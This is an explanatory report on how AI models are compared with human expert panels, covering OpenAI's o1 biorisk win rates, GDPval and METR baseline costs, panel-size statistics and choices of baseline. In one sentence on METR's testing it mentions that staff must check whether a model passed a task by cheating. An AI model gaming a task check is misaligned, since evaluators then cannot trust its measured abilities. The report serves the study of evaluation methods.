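# Comparing AI model outputs with human expert baselines: panel costs and the effects of length, typos and detail

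## How a model is compared with human experts

A human baseline is the score that a defined group of people gets on the same tasks as an AI model. Researchers and AI companies use baselines to judge whether a model does worse than people, equally well or better. A group made up of specialists in the field is called an expert panel. The measured gap is the difference between the model's score and the human score, whatever its cause, and many things besides skill can contribute to it.

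### The o1 comparison

OpenAI (2024) compared o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, with human experts on long-form questions from its biological risk tests. It reported the results on December 5, 2024 in o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Forty-six biology experts with PhDs made thousands of paired comparisons. In each, an evaluator saw one answer by a model and one by a human expert, and judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The evaluators preferred o1's answer 75% of the time on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution. These figures are win rates, the shares of paired comparisons that went to the model, and don't measure how many of o1's answers were right.

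OpenAI reused expert answers from an earlier evaluation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, experts and novices in that evaluation were randomly assigned to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI kept the three best-scoring answers from the experts who had only the internet and drew one at random for each comparison. o1 was therefore compared with strong expert answers, which should have made winning harder. OpenAI also had the answers "appropriately formatted to control for stylistic differences", presumably because it thought style could sway the evaluators. The card does not explain what the formatting involved, how many questions there were, or how ties counted.

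An earlier edition of the same comparison, in OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, had 44 evaluators and 5,575 comparisons, and covered o1-preview (an early version of o1) and o1-mini (a faster one). Together the two editions give these win rates against the expert answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
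| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 (December edition) | 75% | 69% | 80% |

The o1-mini results are unusual because evaluators found its procedures much easier to carry out than the experts', but its answers no easier to understand. Whether o1-mini did better than the experts therefore depends on which of these two ratings is used.

All four rows describe research versions without the extra safety training that the public versions received. OpenAI left out the public versions' overall win rates because those versions consistently refused some parts of the test. The December card also describes the o1 in its risk tests as near-final. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying these tests used an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) that followed instructions less well than the released model. The 75% result therefore comes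 from a model that customers never used.

### The steps, and the two jobs experts do

To compare a model with human experts, researchers have to choose tasks, recruit experts to do them, collect answers from the experts and the model, prepare both sets of answers for grading, grade them, and combine the grades into a number. Choices made at each step can change the result.

The first step is choosing the tasks, because they determine what "expert-level" means. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to build tasks from their actual work. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a task took about seven hours. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a forerunner of the o1 comparison, a task took 20 to 30 minutes. A model that matches experts on half-hour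 research questions may not match them on a day's work. Even the GDPval tasks include the full context from the start, whereas in ordinary jobs people often have to find out what the client wants.

In the forerunner study, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Everyone had internet access, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants did five tasks in random order in a proctored session of up to five hours. The experts worked at a secure site and handed over their phones. OpenAI said afterwards that studies of this quality are expensive, which helps explain why it later reused old expert answers.

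Most studies try to blind the graders by hiding whether a person or a model wrote each answer. For o1, OpenAI reformatted the answers. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, so that graders would judge what the models had produced. They acknowledged that graders may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Reformatting can remove such clues, but it can also alter the answer.

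In these studies, an expert can be an answerer, who writes an answer for the human side, or a grader, who scores answers or chooses between them. Summaries often confuse the two roles. A grader can also be automated (a language model prompted or trained to grade). The 46 experts in the o1 comparison were graders, so their number affects how well OpenAI measured preferences, not how many experts o1 was compared with. That was at most three per question, if "the top three" means the top three for each question. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional professionals to grade. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, also ask developers to describe graders and baseline participants under separate headings. Some studies use experts in only one role. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care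 Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared the answers of several AI systems with one another, so the win rates contain no human baseline.

The last step is to summarize the panel's results as a single figure, and the choice of figure can by itself decide whether the model beats the experts. OpenAI has for years used a set of 108 short-answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols, with a baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs. The median scientist scored 42%, according to the December 2024 card, while the panel's consensus scored 57%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* of 2026 instead uses the 80th percentile of the same kind of panel, which is 54%. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 43.5%, slightly above the median but well below the other two figures.

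### Three ways of scoring

The simplest design uses an answer key. Each question has a fixed correct answer, and the grader, usually a program, checks whether the response matches it. In one test in the GPT-5.6 card, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Tone, spelling and length have almost no effect on the score, because the grader checks only which statements were selected.

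A rubric lists the criteria a grader uses to score a free-text answer and the points each is worth. For the forerunner study, the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a detailed rubric for each task, with separate ten-point scales for accuracy, completeness and innovation. An answer that missed an early step earned no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part, since the work would already have failed. One outside expert scored the answers without knowing which participants had used a model, a second confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. Style can still affect a rubric score, because the grader has to recognise in the text that a criterion has been met, and a longer answer has more chances to meet one.

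In a paired preference design, such as the o1 comparison and GDPval, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Style can influence the result most in this design, because the grader weighs two whole texts and because a criterion such as ease of understanding is partly about style. Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately have their graders consider structure, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, and count this as an advantage. That seems right for a slide deck, but it is more of a problem in a safety test of whether a procedure would work.

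Win rates can mislead because studies count ties differently. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, so the professionals won more than half. In the clinical study, a specialist system called OE won 45.0% of its accuracy comparisons with GPT-5.5, which the study describes as OE outperforming GPT-5.5. That figure must exclude ties, because OE could win 45% and still come out ahead only if the graders called many pairs equal. OpenAI published no tie rule for o1, so its 75% win rate could mean 25% losses or somewhat fewer.

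The December 2024 card also shows that the same model family can compare very differently with experts from one test to another. The o1 versions beat selected expert answers on accuracy in the paired comparison, but scored below the median expert on the 108 short-answer questions. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, they beat the median expert (57%) but not the panel's consensus (80%). Any one of these results alone would mislead a reader about how o1 compared with experts. The questions and panels also differed between tests, so the scoring design alone may not explain the different results.

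### What the measured gap contains

The measured gap between a model and human experts combines four things. The first is substance, meaning that one side's answers are more correct or more useful. The second is style, which covers features that could change while the substance stayed the same, such as layout, tone, spelling and padding. The third is unequal conditions, because the two sides rarely take the same test. The fourth is sampling noise, which comes from the chance selection of questions, experts and graders. The study reports a single number that doesn't show how much each contributed, and most readers attribute the whole gap to substance.

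Style and substance are hard to separate, even in principle. In the earlier GPT-4 study, participants with access to the model wrote longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI could not tell whether these participants knew more or had only recorded more, because people who search the internet do not always write down the details they find, even those they consider important. Later studies try to separate style from substance by rewriting answers into a common style or correcting scores for length. The formatting in the o1 comparison was an early attempt to do this, but it was largely undescribed.

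The conditions of a comparison can favour either side. Drawing from the three best expert answers favoured the humans, but the experts had written their answers for an earlier evaluation that scored them with rubrics, and they may not have known that other experts would later judge how easy their text was to follow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns more generally that experts with too little time, poor tools or weak incentives produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) raises a related concern from cognitive science, using Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is the underlying ability. If people and machines receive a task in different ways, their performance may differ even when their competence does not.

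Noise is the only component that ordinary statistics can estimate. In the clinical study, OE's 45.0% had a 95% confidence interval of 38.8% to 51.3%, or about six points each way. The September 2024 comparison had 5,575 judgements, or about 1,100 for each of the five model versions if they were split evenly. If those judgements were independent, a win rate of 72% would be accurate to within three points. The true uncertainty is larger because the same 44 people made all the judgements and the same few expert answers were used repeatedly, so one clumsy answer could count against the human side many times. The published figures don't give enough information to calculate how much larger it is.

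Small panels and short tests make these comparisons less reliable. One threshold in the GPT-5.6 card is the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of one or two people. On that test and another with 60 questions, the best GPT-5.6 model scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggested that the drops could be noise.

### Why people want the comparison

If a model scores 60% on a new test, nobody can tell whether that is alarming without knowing what a specialist would score. The comparison matters most when a company has promised to act once a model reaches a certain level of capability. In 2026 OpenAI compared its GPT-5.6 models with expert-based thresholds on four laboratory-skill tests. The models passed three, and OpenAI treated them as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a rating that brings extra safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do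 the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a poor score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a score above the experts' is ambiguous because real projects contain difficulties that question sets leave out.

Companies also use comparisons with human experts to announce progress. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 by claiming that it exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on a set of physics, biology and chemistry problems. McCaslin and colleagues complain that some model reports claim results above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from the spring of 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard and found noticeable differences.

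Hospitals and employers want to know whether to use a tool and for what. Style may well belong in their scores, since a doctor between patients benefits from an answer that is quick to read. A safety team that wants to know whether a procedure would work has good reason to leave style out. The o1 comparison served a safety team, but two of its three criteria rewarded answers for being easy to follow or carry out.

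## What an expert panel costs, and why

The cost of comparing a model with experts has four parts: recruiting and screening the experts, paying them to write answers, paying them to grade, and overhead such as software and security. As a formula:

Total cost = R + (T × a × w) + (M × T × s × g × c) + O

R is the cost of recruiting and screening, O is overhead, and T is the number of tasks. In the writing term, a is the number of human answers per task and w is the price of one answer. In the grading term, M is the number of models, s is the number of outputs from each model per task, g is the number of graders per output, and c is the price of one grading.

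Researchers pay for the human answers once and can then compare them with any number of models, as OpenAI did when it reused old expert answers for o1. They pay for grading again with every new model, because someone has to read the new outputs. Most recruiting and overhead costs come at the start, although some graders leave and have to be replaced, and a secure room costs money every time.

The share of the total cost that recurs depends on the scoring design. With an answer key, a program does the grading and c is close to zero, so nearly all the money goes on the human scores. In a paired preference design, an expert has to read two whole answers for each judgement, so grading can easily become the largest cost.

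### GDPval's costs

Patwardhan and colleagues published enough about GDPval to estimate its writing and grading costs. Their main results come from a subset of 220 tasks. For each task, they took three outputs from each model and had three people grade each output, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 gradings per model. A grading took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average, so grading each new model takes about 3,600 hours of experts' time and costs about $170,000. A human deliverable (the finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck) took 404 minutes and cost $361 on average, so writing all 220 was a one-time cost of about $79,000.

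Grading a single model costs more than twice as much as producing the entire human baseline. At these rates, grading the paper's seven models would cost about $1.2 million. Grading all 1,320 tasks in the full benchmark the same way would cost about $1 million per model.

These amounts are estimates and could be too high or too low. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated them by multiplying working time by the median US wage for each occupation. They recruited unusually experienced people and say median wages probably understate what such people cost.

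But the 109-minute average probably overstates the time. It covers a grader's first look at a task, which includes reading the request and its reference files. Someone who grades a second output for the same task can skip much of that reading. Graders could also rank several deliverables at once. According to another part of the paper, a comparison took over an hour on average. At exactly an hour each, 1,980 gradings would cost about $94,000, so $94,000 to $170,000 per model is a reasonable range at median wages.

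The writing cost is also uncertain because the experts reported their own times, although other reviewers checked those times. A separate summary in the paper gives higher averages for the same 220 tasks, 9.5 hours and $398 per task, which would raise the total to about $88,000. A few long tasks account for much of that total. The median task costs $175, the most expensive costs $4,114, and more than three quarters cost less than the average.

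Screening adds costs that these figures leave out. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks. Each of the 44 occupations had at least five qualified professionals, or at least 220 in all, so there were probably more than 2,200 applicants. If OpenAI's staff spent half an hour on each (a figure assumed for illustration), screening would have taken over 1,100 hours.

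Checking the tasks also took expert time. Each task in the full set went through an average of five human reviews, about 6,600 in total, before any model attempted it.

Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the limitations of GDPval and offer an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses an automated grader for its tests of open-ended questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, write that having experts grade every answer is too expensive and slow to be practical. For each new model, experts typically grade 50 answers per evaluation to check the automated grader, which grades the rest. That is about a fortieth of GDPval's 1,980, and each grading is also quicker because the answers are only 100 to 400 words long.

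### What other studies paid

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gets its human baseline by timing skilled people on software tasks. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Programs check whether the model's solutions work, so people have little grading to do for each new model.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Nearly all of that time was spent on 558 attempts at the longer tasks, because the other tasks take 30 seconds or less. Only 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded, and METR generally bases a task's length on successful attempts alone, so it needed an average of nearly nine hours of work for each success.

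In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR researcher David Rein estimated from memory that the baselines for the main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. METR has paid developers $50 or $150 an hour in other studies, and at those rates the 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000 or $379,000. The hours include a separate set of research-engineering tasks that Rein left out, so the two estimates are compatible, but the true figure is probably nearer the top of his range. Rein also said that creating the tasks cost more than the baselines.

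METR saves on recruiting by finding people mainly through its staff's professional networks. These recruits still have to pass a qualification task in their field, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Other projects paid much less. For *DeepFact* (2026), PhD students checked factual claims in AI-written research reports from their own specialties. They worked more than 400 hours at about $30 an hour, for a total of roughly $12,000. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice in China, researchers hired two people with master's degrees in law through a data annotation company. Each reviewed 800 short consultations in 15 hours, or just over a minute per consultation. Undergraduates had drafted the consultations for $560 in total.

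The hourly rates below also include those from two studies of how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. METR (2026) compared the two studies in a February update.

| Study | People and work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Developers working on their own projects | $150 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals writing deliverables | about $54, from median wages |
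| METR, from August 2025 | Developers working on their own projects | $50 |
| *DeepFact* | PhD students checking facts | about $30 |
| *LexPilot* | Law graduates reviewing consultations | $15 |
| *LexPilot* | Undergraduates drafting consultations | $7 |

The highest rate for people described as experts is ten times the lowest. Location explains some of this, and *DeepFact* adjusts its pay by region. The work also differs, since deciding whether a legal question is complete takes less skill and time than fixing a large program. A low rate limits who will join a panel, though it doesn't prove that the panel was weak.

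An hourly rate also doesn't show how much preparation experts need. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, 24 experts each spent 4 to 16 paid hours, or 96 to 384 hours in total, reading about their field and writing a short literature review before they saw the full task. At least two experts then attempted each task, and only the best attempt became the baseline. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 professional tasks, gave its experts an exam and a trial assignment, which a senior colleague had to review.

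Some researchers skip the human baseline. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that gather information online and organize it into documents, has no controlled baseline and instead estimates human completion times from the editing history of documents that its annotators had already made. Its appendix prices a controlled baseline at $4,950, for 110 tasks with one person each at $15 an hour, or about three hours per task. At GDPval's average wage, the same work would cost nearly $18,000.

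### Security and other overhead

OpenAI said in 2024 that its trial with 50 biologists and 50 students had been expensive because of participant payments, software development and security. It looked for savings, but found that most of the costs came from security rules it would not relax or from the number of participants and the time each one needed.

The time spent answering can't have been the whole cost. The median expert took 3.03 hours to finish and the median student 3.16, so 100 people worked for roughly 310 hours. Even at $150 an hour, METR's highest rate, their time would have cost less than $50,000. Much of the remaining work came before anyone answered a question. Every participant had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. They also took training on research with dangerous uses, handling sensitive information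 and working with language models. The secure site and the proctors for the experts were further costs.

Security concerns raised the study's price and also limited its size. Each participant learned something about making biological weapons, and OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat the study without exposing many more people to that information, so it would have kept the number of participants low even with a larger budget.

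### Why small panels are a statistical problem

Nineteen scientists supplied the baseline for OpenAI's 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Suppose the true scores of such scientists have a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), which means that about two thirds of them are within 12 points of the average. The average of 19 randomly chosen scientists then has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 12 / √19, or about ±5.4 points.

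Asking each scientist more questions makes the 19 individual scores more precise, but it doesn't remove this error, because another 19 scientists would still have a different average. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of experts, so halving it takes four times as many, or 76.

The next table also includes the effect of luck on scores in a short test. It assumes that each expert answers a separate random set of questions and gets about half of them right.

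| Questions per expert | Margin with 19 experts | Margin with 76 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±7.0 | ±3.5 |
| 100 | ±5.8 | ±2.9 |
| 400 | ±5.5 | ±2.8 |
| No limit | ±5.4 | ±2.7 |

A panel of 19 experts who answer 100 questions each produces 1,900 answers, and so does a panel of 76 who answer 25 each. Writing the answers costs about the same for both, but the larger panel has a margin of error of ±3.5 points instead of ±5.8. It also requires recruiting and screening another 57 people. When screening is expensive, researchers have a financial reason to choose the less precise design and ask a few experts many questions.

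The best GPT-5.6 model beat the median scientist on the protocol questions by only 1.5 points. If scientists vary as much as in this example, a different group of 19 could easily have had a median above the model's score. This uncertainty matters for claims about scientists in general, but not for the claim that the model beat the median of these 19.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend calculating the panel size in advance. With the same invented spread, a margin of ±2 points requires 139 experts and a margin of ±1 point requires 554. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the total number of people in a human baseline, and readers can't work out the margin without that number.

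Studies that compare two groups of people need even more participants, because both averages are uncertain. OpenAI's trial had about 25 people in each of its four groups. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, although it would have been if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

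GDPval's gradings, like the judgements in the o1 comparison, are not independent, because the nine gradings for each task share the same request and human deliverable. If all 1,980 were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ±2.2 points. If all nine gradings for each task always agreed, there would be only 220 independent results and the margin would be ±6.6 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Nine gradings cost $774 and a new human deliverable costs $361, so some of the grading money might be better spent on extra tasks, even after the cost of creating and reviewing them.

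METR's human times have a similar weakness, since only a few people attempt each task. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data. METR treats the average successful time for a task as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals around models' time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's small panels are therefore good enough to show how fast models are improving, but they are much weaker evidence of how long a task a given model can do.

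### Why the cost keeps rising

As models improve, researchers need tasks that take people longer to complete in order to tell the models apart. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In May 2026, METR warned in its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

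Rein said baselines get pretty expensive once tasks last weeks or months. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000. If half the attempts fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks in 2025, three successful attempts cost about $36,000. A set of 50 such tasks would cost $1.8 million. Fifty month-long tasks, at 167 working hours each, would cost about $7.5 million.

Researchers can estimate the human time instead of measuring it. METR did this for 21 of its 169 tasks in 2025. For a project to speed up the training of a small language model, it interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model for estimates, as The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% speed gain. METR assumed $150 an hour and put the cost at roughly $2,500 per percentage point, an estimate it called very uncertain.

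Estimates of how long a task takes a person are cheap, but using them can change the result. METR repeated its time-horizon analysis on another set of programming tasks, where annotators had estimated how long an engineer would need. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. METR found that the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would make progress look faster than it was.

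Longer tasks also tend to be too open-ended for programs to check the answers. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. A task like that brings back the grading cost that METR's original method mostly avoided, and METR has to pay it for every model.

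Companies also release models faster than evaluators can test them. METR added seven new models to its running list between February 3 and May 8, 2026. Grading seven models at GDPval's rates would cost about $1.2 million. Programs do most of METR's scoring, but each model still takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether it passed a task by cheating. In May, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no published time horizon.

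Finally, many experts no longer want to work without AI. METR's first developer study, in early 2025, found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose the tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. This time, more of the people METR approached refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without it.

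In the second study, AI cut working time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. It attributes their absence mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but says that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

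Newer studies let experts use some AI. The experts in *TasteVal* used Claude Opus 4.8 to write their code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

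These designs make recruiting easier, but they measure what people can do with a particular AI tool. When a better tool comes out, researchers who want an up-to-date baseline have to pay for new human answers.

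## Which experts are asked, and under what conditions

Once researchers have a panel's answers, they have to decide which human score the model must beat. They usually choose the average, the median (the score of the person in the middle), the best individual score or the consensus (the score of the answers that the panel gives as a group). These figures can be far apart even when they come from the same answers. In this invented example, three experts answer five questions:

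| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Expert B | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
| Expert C | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 60% |
| Majority vote | right | right | right | right | right | 100% |

The experts' average score is 67%, their median is 60%, the best expert scores 80% and the consensus scores 100%. A model that scores 70% would be above the average and the median but below the best expert and the consensus.

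The vote is more accurate than any single expert here because the experts make different mistakes. If they all had the same misconception, the vote would be wrong too. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer can win even when most of the panel gets the question wrong. With 19 experts, seven votes are enough if the other 12 split evenly among three wrong options.

OpenAI tested o1 on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field rarely write down. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific chose questions that should be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know people who have. Every version of o1 scored between the expert panel's median (57%) and its consensus (80%), so whether o1 beat the experts depends on which of the two scores is used as the baseline.

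ProtocolQA has 108 questions about how to fix a published procedure with a serious error added. Each question includes the faulty procedure and describes the failed result. Every version of o1 scored below both the median of the 19 scientists (42%) and their consensus (57%), so the choice between those two baselines made no difference.

The consensus was 23 points above the median on the tacit-knowledge test and 15 points above it on ProtocolQA. This may be because practical know-how is scattered, so each expert can fill gaps in what the others know. The format may also matter. A panel can easily vote on multiple-choice answers, but 19 scientists who write their own answers will rarely produce the same one. OpenAI does not explain how it formed a consensus from the written answers, or whether the scientists discussed the questions.

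For BioLP-Bench, another test about laboratory protocols, OpenAI used the average expert score published by the benchmark's creators, 38.4%. The o1 versions scored 33% to 34%, and o1-preview scored 36%. The same document therefore uses "expert baseline" in three different ways within a few pages.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has compared models with both the best individual expert score and the median. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that this OpenAI model, which selected organisations received in June 2026, scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median expert on every task.

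A model that beats the best expert on a panel has also beaten the panel's average and median, but it may still lose to the consensus. The best expert's score is partly luck, and the top score tends to rise as a panel grows, even if the new members are no better than the old ones.

The median is suitable for testing whether a model does as well as a typical specialist, while the consensus is better for testing whether it does as well as a team. In a comparison with the consensus, the model should also get several attempts and a vote among them. In a safety test, a high bar can delay action. A company that waited for its model to beat the consensus on tacit knowledge would have taken no action over o1, which already scored higher than at least half the experts. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend agreeing in detail with the people who will use the results on which human group to use, and on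 whether they would be concerned if a model outperformed it.

### Specialists, generalists and the format of the test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which uses text and images to ask about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the experts answered questions within their own speciality. A model has to answer all the questions, so it is compared with a different specialist in each area. This comparison is demanding because a single virologist would probably do worse on the whole test than in their own speciality.

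Even so, models quickly overtook the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives an expert score of 22.2% and cites the benchmark's original 2025 results, in which the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even in their own areas of expertise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in 2026.

An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement in a list and no false ones, so an expert score of 22% can reflect much higher accuracy on individual statements. If a question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time, the expert would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵).

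Developers have also used an easier version of the test, in which only one answer is correct. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time in that version, compared with about 3% when any combination of the five statements could be correct. OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on an early set of 350 questions in the easier format. It scored 35% in the stricter format, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*.

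Comparing o1's 59% with the experts' 22.2% would put o1 37 points ahead, but its lead was about 13 points when both were tested in the same format. Most of the 37-point gap would come from the difference in format, and perhaps a little from changes to the question set. The easier version also didn't show the improvement from o1 to OpenAI's later model o3. Both scored 59% on it, but in the stricter format o3 scored 44%, nine points more than o1.

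OpenAI avoided this problem with ProtocolQA. It changed the original multiple-choice questions to free text to make the test harder and more realistic, then collected new answers from the 19 scientists in that format. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also prefer free text, partly because models can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others.

A panel of generalists sets a lower bar than a panel of specialists. According to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies of medical diagnosis in which AI models were right 52.1% of the time on average. The models did about as well as non-expert doctors (the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance) but 15.8 points worse than expert doctors. Current models are much stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that the same AI answers can match doctors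 or fall well short of them, depending on the doctors' expertise.

### Novices with a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could bring people without training in biology up to expert level. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered questions from the VCT and five other written tests over two months. They alternated between tasks with only the internet and tasks on which they could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Claude. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks involving coding and experimental design, with or without models.

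With models, participants' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe these participants as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, the latter higher than the experts' score. Novices with models also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but the experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

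The conditions favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. The extra time can't explain why novices did better with models than without them, because they had the same time limit in both conditions. Without models, their scores also changed little as time passed.

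Extra time may explain part of the novices' lead over the experts. When the novices used models, their scores kept rising over time on most tests. Zhang and colleagues asked for a best guess every 30 minutes, so the novices' first guesses would be a fairer comparison with the experts' answers.

The lead on the VCT was also small, at 5.5 points. Two novices worked on each of 60 questions. Even if that produced 120 independent answers with models, the margin of error around 27.7% would be about ±8 points. The difference between 5.1% and 27.7% is much too large for sampling error to explain. The study is therefore strong evidence that models help novices, but weaker evidence that novices with models are better than experts.

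No group of experts used models in this comparison, so it can't show whether expertise still helps once everyone has a model. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices did not know when to trust the models.

People and models took different versions of one long virology task. The researchers accidentally left out of the human version the instructions for three of the ten grading criteria in one section. They graded people on the other seven and did not regrade the models. People also received the key scientific paper, while the models had to find it. Two of the four models refused most or all of the questions and got zero for each refusal. These differences bias the comparison in different directions, and Zhang and colleagues warn readers to interpret the results with them in mind.

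### Doctors who consult by text chat

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations. Actors played patients in 149 scenarios modelled on a standard practical exam for doctors. Each actor consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors and the actors then rated the consultations.

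AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors. The specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors on 24 of 26. The journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, has 159 scenarios, and in it the specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26.

Doctors rarely diagnose patients by typing. They normally hear the patient's voice and see how the patient moves, and in a clinic they can examine the patient. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors in their study were not used to consulting by text chat and that the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. They used text chat because it allows language models to talk to patients on a large scale.

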